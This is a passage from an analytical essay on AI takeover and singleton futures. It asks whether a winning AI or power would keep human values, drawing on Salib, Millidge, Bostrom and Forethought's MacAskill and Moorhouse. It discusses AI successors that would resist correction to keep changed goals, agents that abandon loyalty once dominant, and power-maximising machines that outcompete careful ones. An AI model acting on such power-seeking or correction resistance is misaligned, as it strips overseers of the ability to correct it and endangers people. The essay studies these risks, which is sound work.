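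An agent content with any successor could do better still, because it uses no resources on checking its successors and counts every one as a success. But its descendants must inherit this contentment, or some will come to care about something specific, such as paperclips, and start checking their own successors. In the model, a tenth of unchecked successors change. The line that doesn't check keeps its advantage only if fewer than about a third of those changes remove the contentment itself. That seems possible, because "something powerful" is a much broader target than "happy lives" and an agent can miss it in fewer ways, but it isn't guaranteed, and the argument depends on it.

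The strongest reply is that checking may come to require very few resources. Someone who answered the forum writer pointed out that agents able to take stars apart could check a successor ten times over with a negligible share of their resources. They would need to work out how to transfer goals only once, perhaps over a handful of redesigns, and could then use the method forever. If checking in the model were ten thousand times as effective, the best policy would use about a thousandth of one percent of resources on checking and let the goals of one successor in a million change, so careless agents would gain almost nothing by checking less.

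The forum writer doubts that anyone can solve the problem permanently, because the mind being checked becomes more capable along with the agent checking it, and each new design may need new methods. This is plausible while technology is improving. Once it stops improving, agents can copy a design they have already tested, and the error correction described earlier should keep the copies accurate. So most of this selection would probably happen early, when agents are redesigning themselves quickly and still have rivals.

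An agent with a definite goal could also decline to build a successor. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI has the same reasons to fear a more capable one as people do. Giving the successor exactly the same goal may not remove the danger. If a machine's goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a stronger machine with the same goal will want to make its own paperclips and will treat its creator as a competitor for steel. The creator also couldn't count on correcting the successor later because, as Salib points out, a successor whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones.

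Careful agents might therefore hold back until they know how to pass on their goals. That would be sensible for an agent without rivals, but in a race it could let careless agents get ahead. Salib expects machines to overcome such problems more easily than people do, because work in algorithmic game theory suggests that they would be good at cooperating. An agreement among careful agents could stop them from racing one another, but it wouldn't stop an agent that doesn't care what its successors want unless the careful agents could enforce it on everyone.

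### An early win by one project

How much of the starting values survives depends greatly on how many rounds of selection come before the contest ends. If 1% of a line's members change their values in each generation and never change back, 95% still hold the original values after five generations, but only about 0.004% after a thousand. Some routes to a singleton involve far more rounds than others.

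One project might get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, for example because growth suddenly accelerates in one country. It would then face few rounds of competition, so it should keep nearly all of its starting values. These needn't be good values, or even values that anybody intended. Millidge notes in his 2025 keynote (*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*) that a singleton which wins at the beginning is free to be completely arbitrary. For example, it might want paperclips forever because somebody once gave it the wrong instruction.

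Values could still change even if one project wins early. The race to be first favours projects that take risks, so the winner may be less thoughtful than the average competitor. An AI that improves itself could also go through a thousand redesigns in a month, and it must check every successor. But if it has no rivals during that month, careless versions don't outcompete careful ones, so its values may change without competition pushing them towards power in particular.

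### A long war of selection

A war that lasts for thousands of generations should preserve the fewest goals other than power. Any goal that slows an agent down will become rare, and one that is merely useless will survive only among agents that deliberately preserve it. This still doesn't prove that the winner will want only power.

Millidge argues that fierce competition often produces variety. Plankton compete constantly in a nearly uniform ocean, but no single species has replaced the others. Energy that an organism uses for one ability isn't available for another, so different kinds specialise. When one kind becomes very common, others do well by evolving ways to exploit or resist it. There may not be a single best competitor, because the winner can depend on the environment, as when a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

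Plankton show only that competition preserves many ways of surviving, since they have no final goals that we know of. Humans are better evidence on whether a winner would want anything except power. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people want friendship, music and games for their own sake, and many use contraception. Selection acts on what an agent does, whatever its motives. Millidge suggests that creatures with limited brains can't calculate every time whether stealing or helping a friend would benefit them, so they follow general rules that usually work, and they come to value those rules.

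Two of the conditions that lead agents to value loyalty for its own sake might disappear in a war between superintelligent machines. If the machines can calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, they don't need to value loyalty. Cooperation is also most useful when the parties are roughly equal. An agent stronger than any one of its rivals still has to worry about all of them together, until it is stronger than all of them combined. At that point it could drop loyalty if it had only ever treated it as a means, but it would stay loyal if it had come to value loyalty for its own sake.

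The number of contestants may matter too. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk by Liam Patell, who used evolutionary game theory to argue that competing states can settle into patterns that preserve their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states. Having fewer competitors also makes it less likely that one will try the most ruthless strategy. Two cautious powers could perhaps both keep their values through a very long rivalry, while a thousand powers would probably include at least one that cared only about growth.

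### A bargain among the survivors

The contestants might also stop fighting and form a singleton together. Millidge imagines minds that merge into a larger one, and he expects the larger mind's values to reflect its members' values. A mind that doesn't care about paperclips has little reason to join one that makes nothing else. He mentions a proposal by the researcher Andrew Critch in which the merged mind adds up its members' goals, giving each a weight. If three powers hold 50%, 30% and 20% of all resources, they might agree to use those shares as the weights.

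Such a bargain can preserve more than you'd expect from the weights. If a dictator wants only a palace on Earth and a civilisation wants happy lives across the universe, both can get nearly everything they want. Bargaining also becomes easier as people grow richer, if each extra unit of wealth is worth less to them than the last. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's argument that people become satisfied quickly enough for prosperity to make conflict less attractive, but adds that this reflects present human psychology, which could change. An agent that wants as much power as possible is never satisfied, so getting richer wouldn't make it more willing to share.

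A power-maximiser that did sign the bargain would get a share like the other parties, and they would have to prevent it from using that share to outgrow them. Weaker groups might get nothing, because nobody needs their consent. The bargain also preserves only the values that still have powerful supporters when the parties agree on it. Most of what the powers originally cared about should survive if they settle before the race has properly begun, but if they wait until after a thousand generations of war, they will divide the universe among whatever goals remain.

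### What power is for

If the winner wants only power, it has nothing else to spend its resources on. Reinvesting them already serves its final goal, and defeating its last rival only lets it grow with less resistance. Premise 3 is false for such an agent, however safe it is. Whether a singleton would spend its resources on its values therefore matters only if the winner kept some other goal.

That goal could be very weak. Suppose the winner cares about growth above all, and about music only when growth isn't at stake. As long as there are empty galaxies within reach, it will put everything into probes, as it did during the war. Once it has settled the last one, reinvesting gains it nothing more, so it could use whatever it doesn't need for upkeep and defence to make music. It might then devote whole galaxies to music even if it made none while it had rivals, unless it regards every star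 used this way as lost power.

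## Whether its goals would resemble human values

A singleton might spend its resources on something worth little to most people, such as a galaxy devoted to music that nobody in it could hear. How likely this is depends on where the singleton's goals come from, and how bad it would be depends on how much of the universe has to go well for the result to count as good.

### Nobody there, or nobody enjoying it

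Bostrom describes two futures in which technology keeps advancing while the things people care about disappear. In one, which he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, uploads make many copies of themselves, and engineers learn to separate mental abilities into modules that work with those from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard are more useful, so they spread. An upload that dislikes arithmetic can rent a module to do its accounts. Later it can rent others to find the right words, or to decide how it should live. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are less efficient, so competitors gradually replace them.

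Eventually there may be only modules and vast collections of them, none conscious. Bostrom points out that we already live among complex organisations, such as companies and states, and value them only for the sake of people. A world of such organisations without people could be extremely rich, but nobody would benefit. He sees no strong reason to expect minds to stay roughly human, though they might if a language module only works well with a mathematics module built to match it. The human design may be the best only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data.

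In his other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers are still conscious, but they spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, art and friendship have disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

How bad this would be depends partly on how the workers feel. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an extract from his book *Superintelligence*, warns against judging by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. A mind shaped for the work might love it. A galaxy full of such workers could be a very good place if pleasant experience is all that makes a life good, but it would still lack much of what makes life worth living if friendship and knowledge matter as well.

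Bostrom is sceptical of one reason to hope that future agents would keep art and play. Dancing, joking and making poetry look useless, yet people did these things even in prehistoric times. They may have served as signals that are hard to fake, like the peacock's tail, which only a fit bird can grow, and future agents might keep them for the same reason. But many displays exist to attract mates, and machines may not need mates. Auditors who can inspect a machine directly might also make displays unnecessary, just as lenders today check a borrower's bank statements rather than his watch. And some displays have no value in themselves, such as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public.

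Competition causes the losses in both of Bostrom's scenarios, so a singleton that forms early could prevent them, while one that forms after a long contest might inherit them. Neither singleton would have much use for signals, because it would have no rivals to impress.

### A wasteland or an alien civilisation

An AI could also lack human values from the start. One AI safety researcher expects that if a superintelligence's makers fail to give it the goals they intended, it would by default turn the universe into a valueless wasteland. The researcher would welcome strange minds with joys we can't yet imagine, but expects something more like endless copies of a tiny molecular squiggle.

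The main reason is that human values come from a particular history. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families and couldn't calculate exactly what each kind act would gain them. Selection also had too little time to narrow their sympathies again. Developers who train a machine to be good at difficult tasks repeat very little of this history. The researcher therefore expects us to share more values with evolved aliens than with a misaligned machine.

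Consciousness may depend on similar accidents. In one thought experiment, a time machine performs random actions and resets the universe unless the result is a universe full of paperclips. Observers in the surviving history would see factories spring up and fend off every attack with what looked like cunning, because any history in which the factories fell would have been reset. But the machine never thinks or feels anything. The researcher concludes that a process can be very good at reaching a goal without having any experiences, and gives about a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of a few hundred independently built superintelligences would be conscious.

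The thought experiment shows only that this is possible in principle. A real machine can't try every sequence of actions, so it must model the world and perhaps itself, and nobody knows whether such modeling comes with experience. The 90% figure also depends on a theory of consciousness that the researcher calls incomplete and doesn't spell out.

The argument from history has a weakness too, because today's machines can learn what kindness is from what people write, without repeating human evolution. Millidge argues that language models already understand abstract values such as kindness and justice, so giving them these values should be easier than copying people's innate drives. But the difficult part is making a machine care about kindness, since it could understand kindness without caring about it, as a swindler does.

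More overlap with human values wouldn't always be better. A singleton that only wanted to make squiggles would have no interest in joy or pain. One that cared about conscious minds might create wonderful lives, or it might be cruel. Both the best and the worst outcomes are therefore more likely to come from minds somewhat like ours.

The forum writer who thinks competition may shape values indefinitely is less pessimistic. Continued competition should eliminate machines rigidly devoted to paperclips, and the survivors might resemble an alien species with many different interests. The writer estimates that a future run by such a species would be worth about 10% as much as one run by humans, and thinks we could raise this figure by deliberately creating successors whose flourishing we would value.

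The 10% is an average, so it could mean that every such future is a tenth as good as ours, or that one in ten is as good as ours and the rest are worthless. The figure also applies to a world where nobody wins outright. A machine that takes over within a month never faces the competition that would eliminate its odd goals. The two forecasts therefore conflict less than they seem to, because the wasteland is most likely after an early victory and the alien civilisation after a long contest.

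### Kindness among equals

Millidge has a more hopeful view of competition. Groups that cooperate usually beat individuals who don't, so competition favoured creatures with feelings that hold groups together. Affection helps them find and keep allies, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Even envy is useful, because it stops one member from becoming strong enough to ignore the rest. Human societies then turned these feelings into ideas such as honour, duty and charity, which each generation teaches to the next. Many mammals have some of the same drives, so Millidge suspects that a society of competing AIs might arrive at similar values if six conditions hold.

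| Condition | Why it favours kindness |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can unite against anyone who abuses them |
| Gains from cooperation | Agents get more by trading than by fighting |
| A risk of cheating and deception | Agents need honesty, and anger at those who lack it |
| Memory and reputation | Someone who cheats today loses partners tomorrow |
| Good communication | Large groups can reach agreements |
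| Limited computing power | Agents follow general rules, such as not stealing, because they can't calculate every case |

A simple game shows why equal power matters so much. Two agents meet repeatedly. If they cooperate, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5, but the partner never cooperates with it again. If the chance of another meeting is always w, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

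3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w),

which is true if w is at least one half. Now suppose one agent is so strong that its partner can't retaliate. It gets 5 at every meeting, which is better than 3 however often they meet. Millidge recognises that a singleton removes the equality on which cooperation rests. Nobody can keep it in check, so everything depends on the goals its makers gave it.

This applies most clearly to a single machine or dictator. An alliance or a world republic might keep its members equal, which would preserve their reasons to treat one another well, but not necessarily their reasons to be kind to outsiders. Other conditions could fail even without a singleton. If AIs could read one another's minds, none could cheat, and they might cooperate perfectly without needing honesty or loyalty. Millidge thinks that might be a good thing, even though much of what we call human values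 would disappear.

Commenters on the talk doubted that such cooperation would amount to kindness. One argued that an agent friendly only out of habit would turn on its allies almost as soon as the habit stopped being useful, just as children stop asking their parents for lifts. Another said that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but that a world containing only companies would be dead.

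Our treatment of other animals supports these doubts. People developed sympathy among rough equals, but they have something close to a singleton's power over chickens. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing over 70 billion land animals. Many groups of people won better treatment by striking or protesting, which chickens can't do. Yet some people give up meat or campaign for animals that can do nothing for them in return. Sympathy can evidently persist without equality in people who value it for its own sake, but most chickens haven't benefited from it.

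### What a power-maximiser might produce by accident

Even a singleton that wants only growth might create some things of value. It would need a great deal of science and engineering to capture galaxies, and Forethought considers the possibility that knowledge, complex systems and feats of engineering are good in themselves. If it is also good for beings to get what they want, the singleton's success might itself have some value, provided the singleton is the kind of being whose wants matter.

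The amounts would depend on what growth required. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who wants books because being well read is useful and so will end up with far fewer. A power-maximiser would similarly stop doing research once new knowledge no longer brought it more territory. Its solar collectors might happen to look magnificent, but there might be nobody to admire them.

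A power-maximiser's copies might still cooperate, though more like the cells of a liver than like friends. It matters more whether efficient thinking requires consciousness. If it does, a power-maximiser could fill the universe with conscious minds, whose lives might be good or terrible. If it doesn't, the power-maximiser has a reason to remove any consciousness that uses energy. One of Millidge's critics shared what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls "deep atheism", and argued that no natural force systematically produces goodness. Someone who replied accepted most of this, but pointed out that competition did produce some goodness in humans.

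### Whether reflection would bring rulers together

Putting a human in charge may seem safer. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay expected even a global dictator to do well under the right conditions. They thought the dictator would work out what makes the future good, come to want it, and mostly bring it about.

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that reasonable, informed people would therefore reach the same moral judgements. The argument has some merit, since many moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a superintelligent adviser could tell them which consequences to expect. Such advisers could also simulate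 what each of us would think after millions of years of reflection.

But past agreement may have other causes. The Mormon Church had long endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Forethought also argues that people agree today partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who set off from the same spot in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

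Rulers might also ignore the results of their reflection. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you suspected that, after countless years of moral reasoning, you would give the money to strangers. Dictators could likewise choose advisers who never question their basic aims, as politicians often do now.

Forethought argues more generally that neither of the main views about morality makes agreement likely. If moral truths exist regardless of what anyone thinks, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange. A ruler might learn it and not care, or refuse to learn it. If there are no such truths, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two rulers who wanted as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best,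 and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

This makes it harder to believe that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If the arguments or experiences themselves lead thoughtful people to the same values, they might lead other kinds of minds there too. If they don't, the values humans share are probably too vague to lead everyone to the same detailed goal.

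Even if reflection doesn't improve a dictator's values, great wealth might still lead the dictator to do good. Once a dictator has a palace, more resources add little comfort, so even a weak wish to do good could determine how almost all the rest is spent. But the remaining resources would go to whichever wish is hardest to satisfy, and that might be a wish to collect galaxies or build ever more shrines rather than to help others. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, could receive $800 billion a year without spending their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

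### How narrow the target may be

Disagreement between rulers would matter less if many different futures were nearly as good as possible. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay that Fin Moorhouse co-wrote for MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that this is unlikely. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free, very happy and at peace, surrounded by unspoilt nature. Even this world could miss most of what was possible, the essay argues. It might be far too small. Its people might own conscious machines as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural. They might also waste resources on achievement when pleasure is what matters, or the reverse.

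MacAskill and Moorhouse explain how one flaw could make the future so much less valuable by treating its value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom or diversity. Each factor gets a random score between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average score is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A future that does better than 99.9% of the others gets about 0.48. A world of clones could therefore score badly for its lack of diversity, however happy they were.

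The result depends heavily on the number of factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of them, the average future might be worth 10²⁰ times less than a nearly ideal one. In the simple model, about 66 factors are enough to produce that gap.

The result also depends on the scores being independent, which may be wrong for a singleton. A single agency might get most things right or most things wrong, depending on its judgement. If all five scores were always equal, the average total would be about 0.17, and the chance of a total above 0.5 would be about 13%, compared with less than one in a thousand for independent scores. On this model, one thoughtful ruler could do much better than a world that settles each question separately, but a careless one could get every question wrong.

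### Trading between values

A very good future might not require everyone to hold good values, if the people who do can trade with the rest. Forethought imagines a majority that wants something like the common-sense utopia and a minority that wants as much wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers this kind of deal the most likely route to a very good future if only a narrow range of futures would be that good.

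Some groups could share the same resources. For example, if one values bliss and another values wisdom, they could create people who are both blissful and wise. But trade helps less when both sides want as much as possible of something very specific. Two people who think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist.

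Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* recommends strengthening institutions that make compromise easier, including democracy and global governance. A singleton could enforce compromises. If it is an alliance, it contains several parties with something to offer, but a dictator who already controls everything has little reason to trade. Forethought warns that when only a few people have power, the best values are less likely to be represented.

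Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat billions of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value if suffering counts for more than happiness. After weighing these arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

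### A thousandth of everything

Suppose a singleton devotes 99.9% of its resources to paperclips and 0.1% to human values, because its makers made it care slightly about people or because someone struck a bargain with it in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that we could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so people would get about 20 million. How good this is depends on how value grows with resources.

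If twice as many galaxies are always twice as good, the outcome is worth a thousandth of what was possible. If value levels off, we could describe it with a formula such as

V = G / (G + h),

where G is the number of galaxies, V can approach but never exceed 1, and h is the number that brings V halfway there.

| Galaxies needed to get halfway (h) | Value of 20 million galaxies, compared with all 20 billion |
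|---|---|
| 1 | Practically 100% |
| 1 million | 95% |
| 20 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 2% |
| Value never levels off | 0.1% |

Someone for whom a single galaxy is halfway to perfection would be almost completely satisfied with twenty million. On the proportional view, twenty million galaxies would achieve only a thousandth of the best possible future, but as Moorhouse says in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a world that achieves only a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren. It could still contain far more happiness than there has ever been on Earth.

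On the proportional view, a 1% chance of getting every galaxy, with extinction otherwise, is ten times as good as getting 20 million galaxies for certain. Many people would find that fanatical. But the levelling-off view is hard to formulate. If the limit applies to everything good in the universe, including whatever distant aliens have created, our contribution is probably so small that value would still be almost proportional to it. To avoid this, the limit has to apply only to the difference we make, and MacAskill and Moorhouse see serious problems with that.

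The table also assumes that the paperclip galaxies contain nothing bad. If the singleton's factories there used suffering workers, their suffering could outweigh everything good in the human galaxies. Some levelling-off views are especially sensitive to this because they count good and bad things separately, so once the value of the good things has levelled off, adding more of them can't make up for the bad. In one natural version, the future misses at least half of its potential value if as little as one part in 10²² of its resources goes towards bad things.

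Much of the disagreement about these futures could come from different views of how value grows with resources, not from different predictions. Suppose two people both think there is a 50% chance that the singleton will give human values 0.1% of its resources and a 50% chance that it will give them nothing. The one whose values level off early expects about 50% of the best possible outcome. The other, who thinks value is proportional to resources, expects 0.05%, a thousand times less. If they both held the proportional view but put the chance of the gift at 10% and 90%, their estimates would differ only by a factor of nine.

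They would also want different things from a negotiation. Raising the human share from 0.1% to 10% would make the outcome a hundred times better for the person with the proportional view, but hardly any better for the other, who would much rather make sure that humans got something.

The curve can't settle every dispute. If the singleton spends nothing on human values and its own projects are worthless, as in the wasteland forecast, both people will value the outcome at zero. The value of a civilisation of alien machines depends on what the forum writer's 10% means. If each of their galaxies is a tenth as good as one of ours, their 20 billion galaxies are as good as 2 billion human ones, which is nearly perfect for someone whose values level off after a few million. If there is instead a one in ten chance that their civilisation is as good as ours, and it is otherwise worthless, both people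 should value it at 10%.
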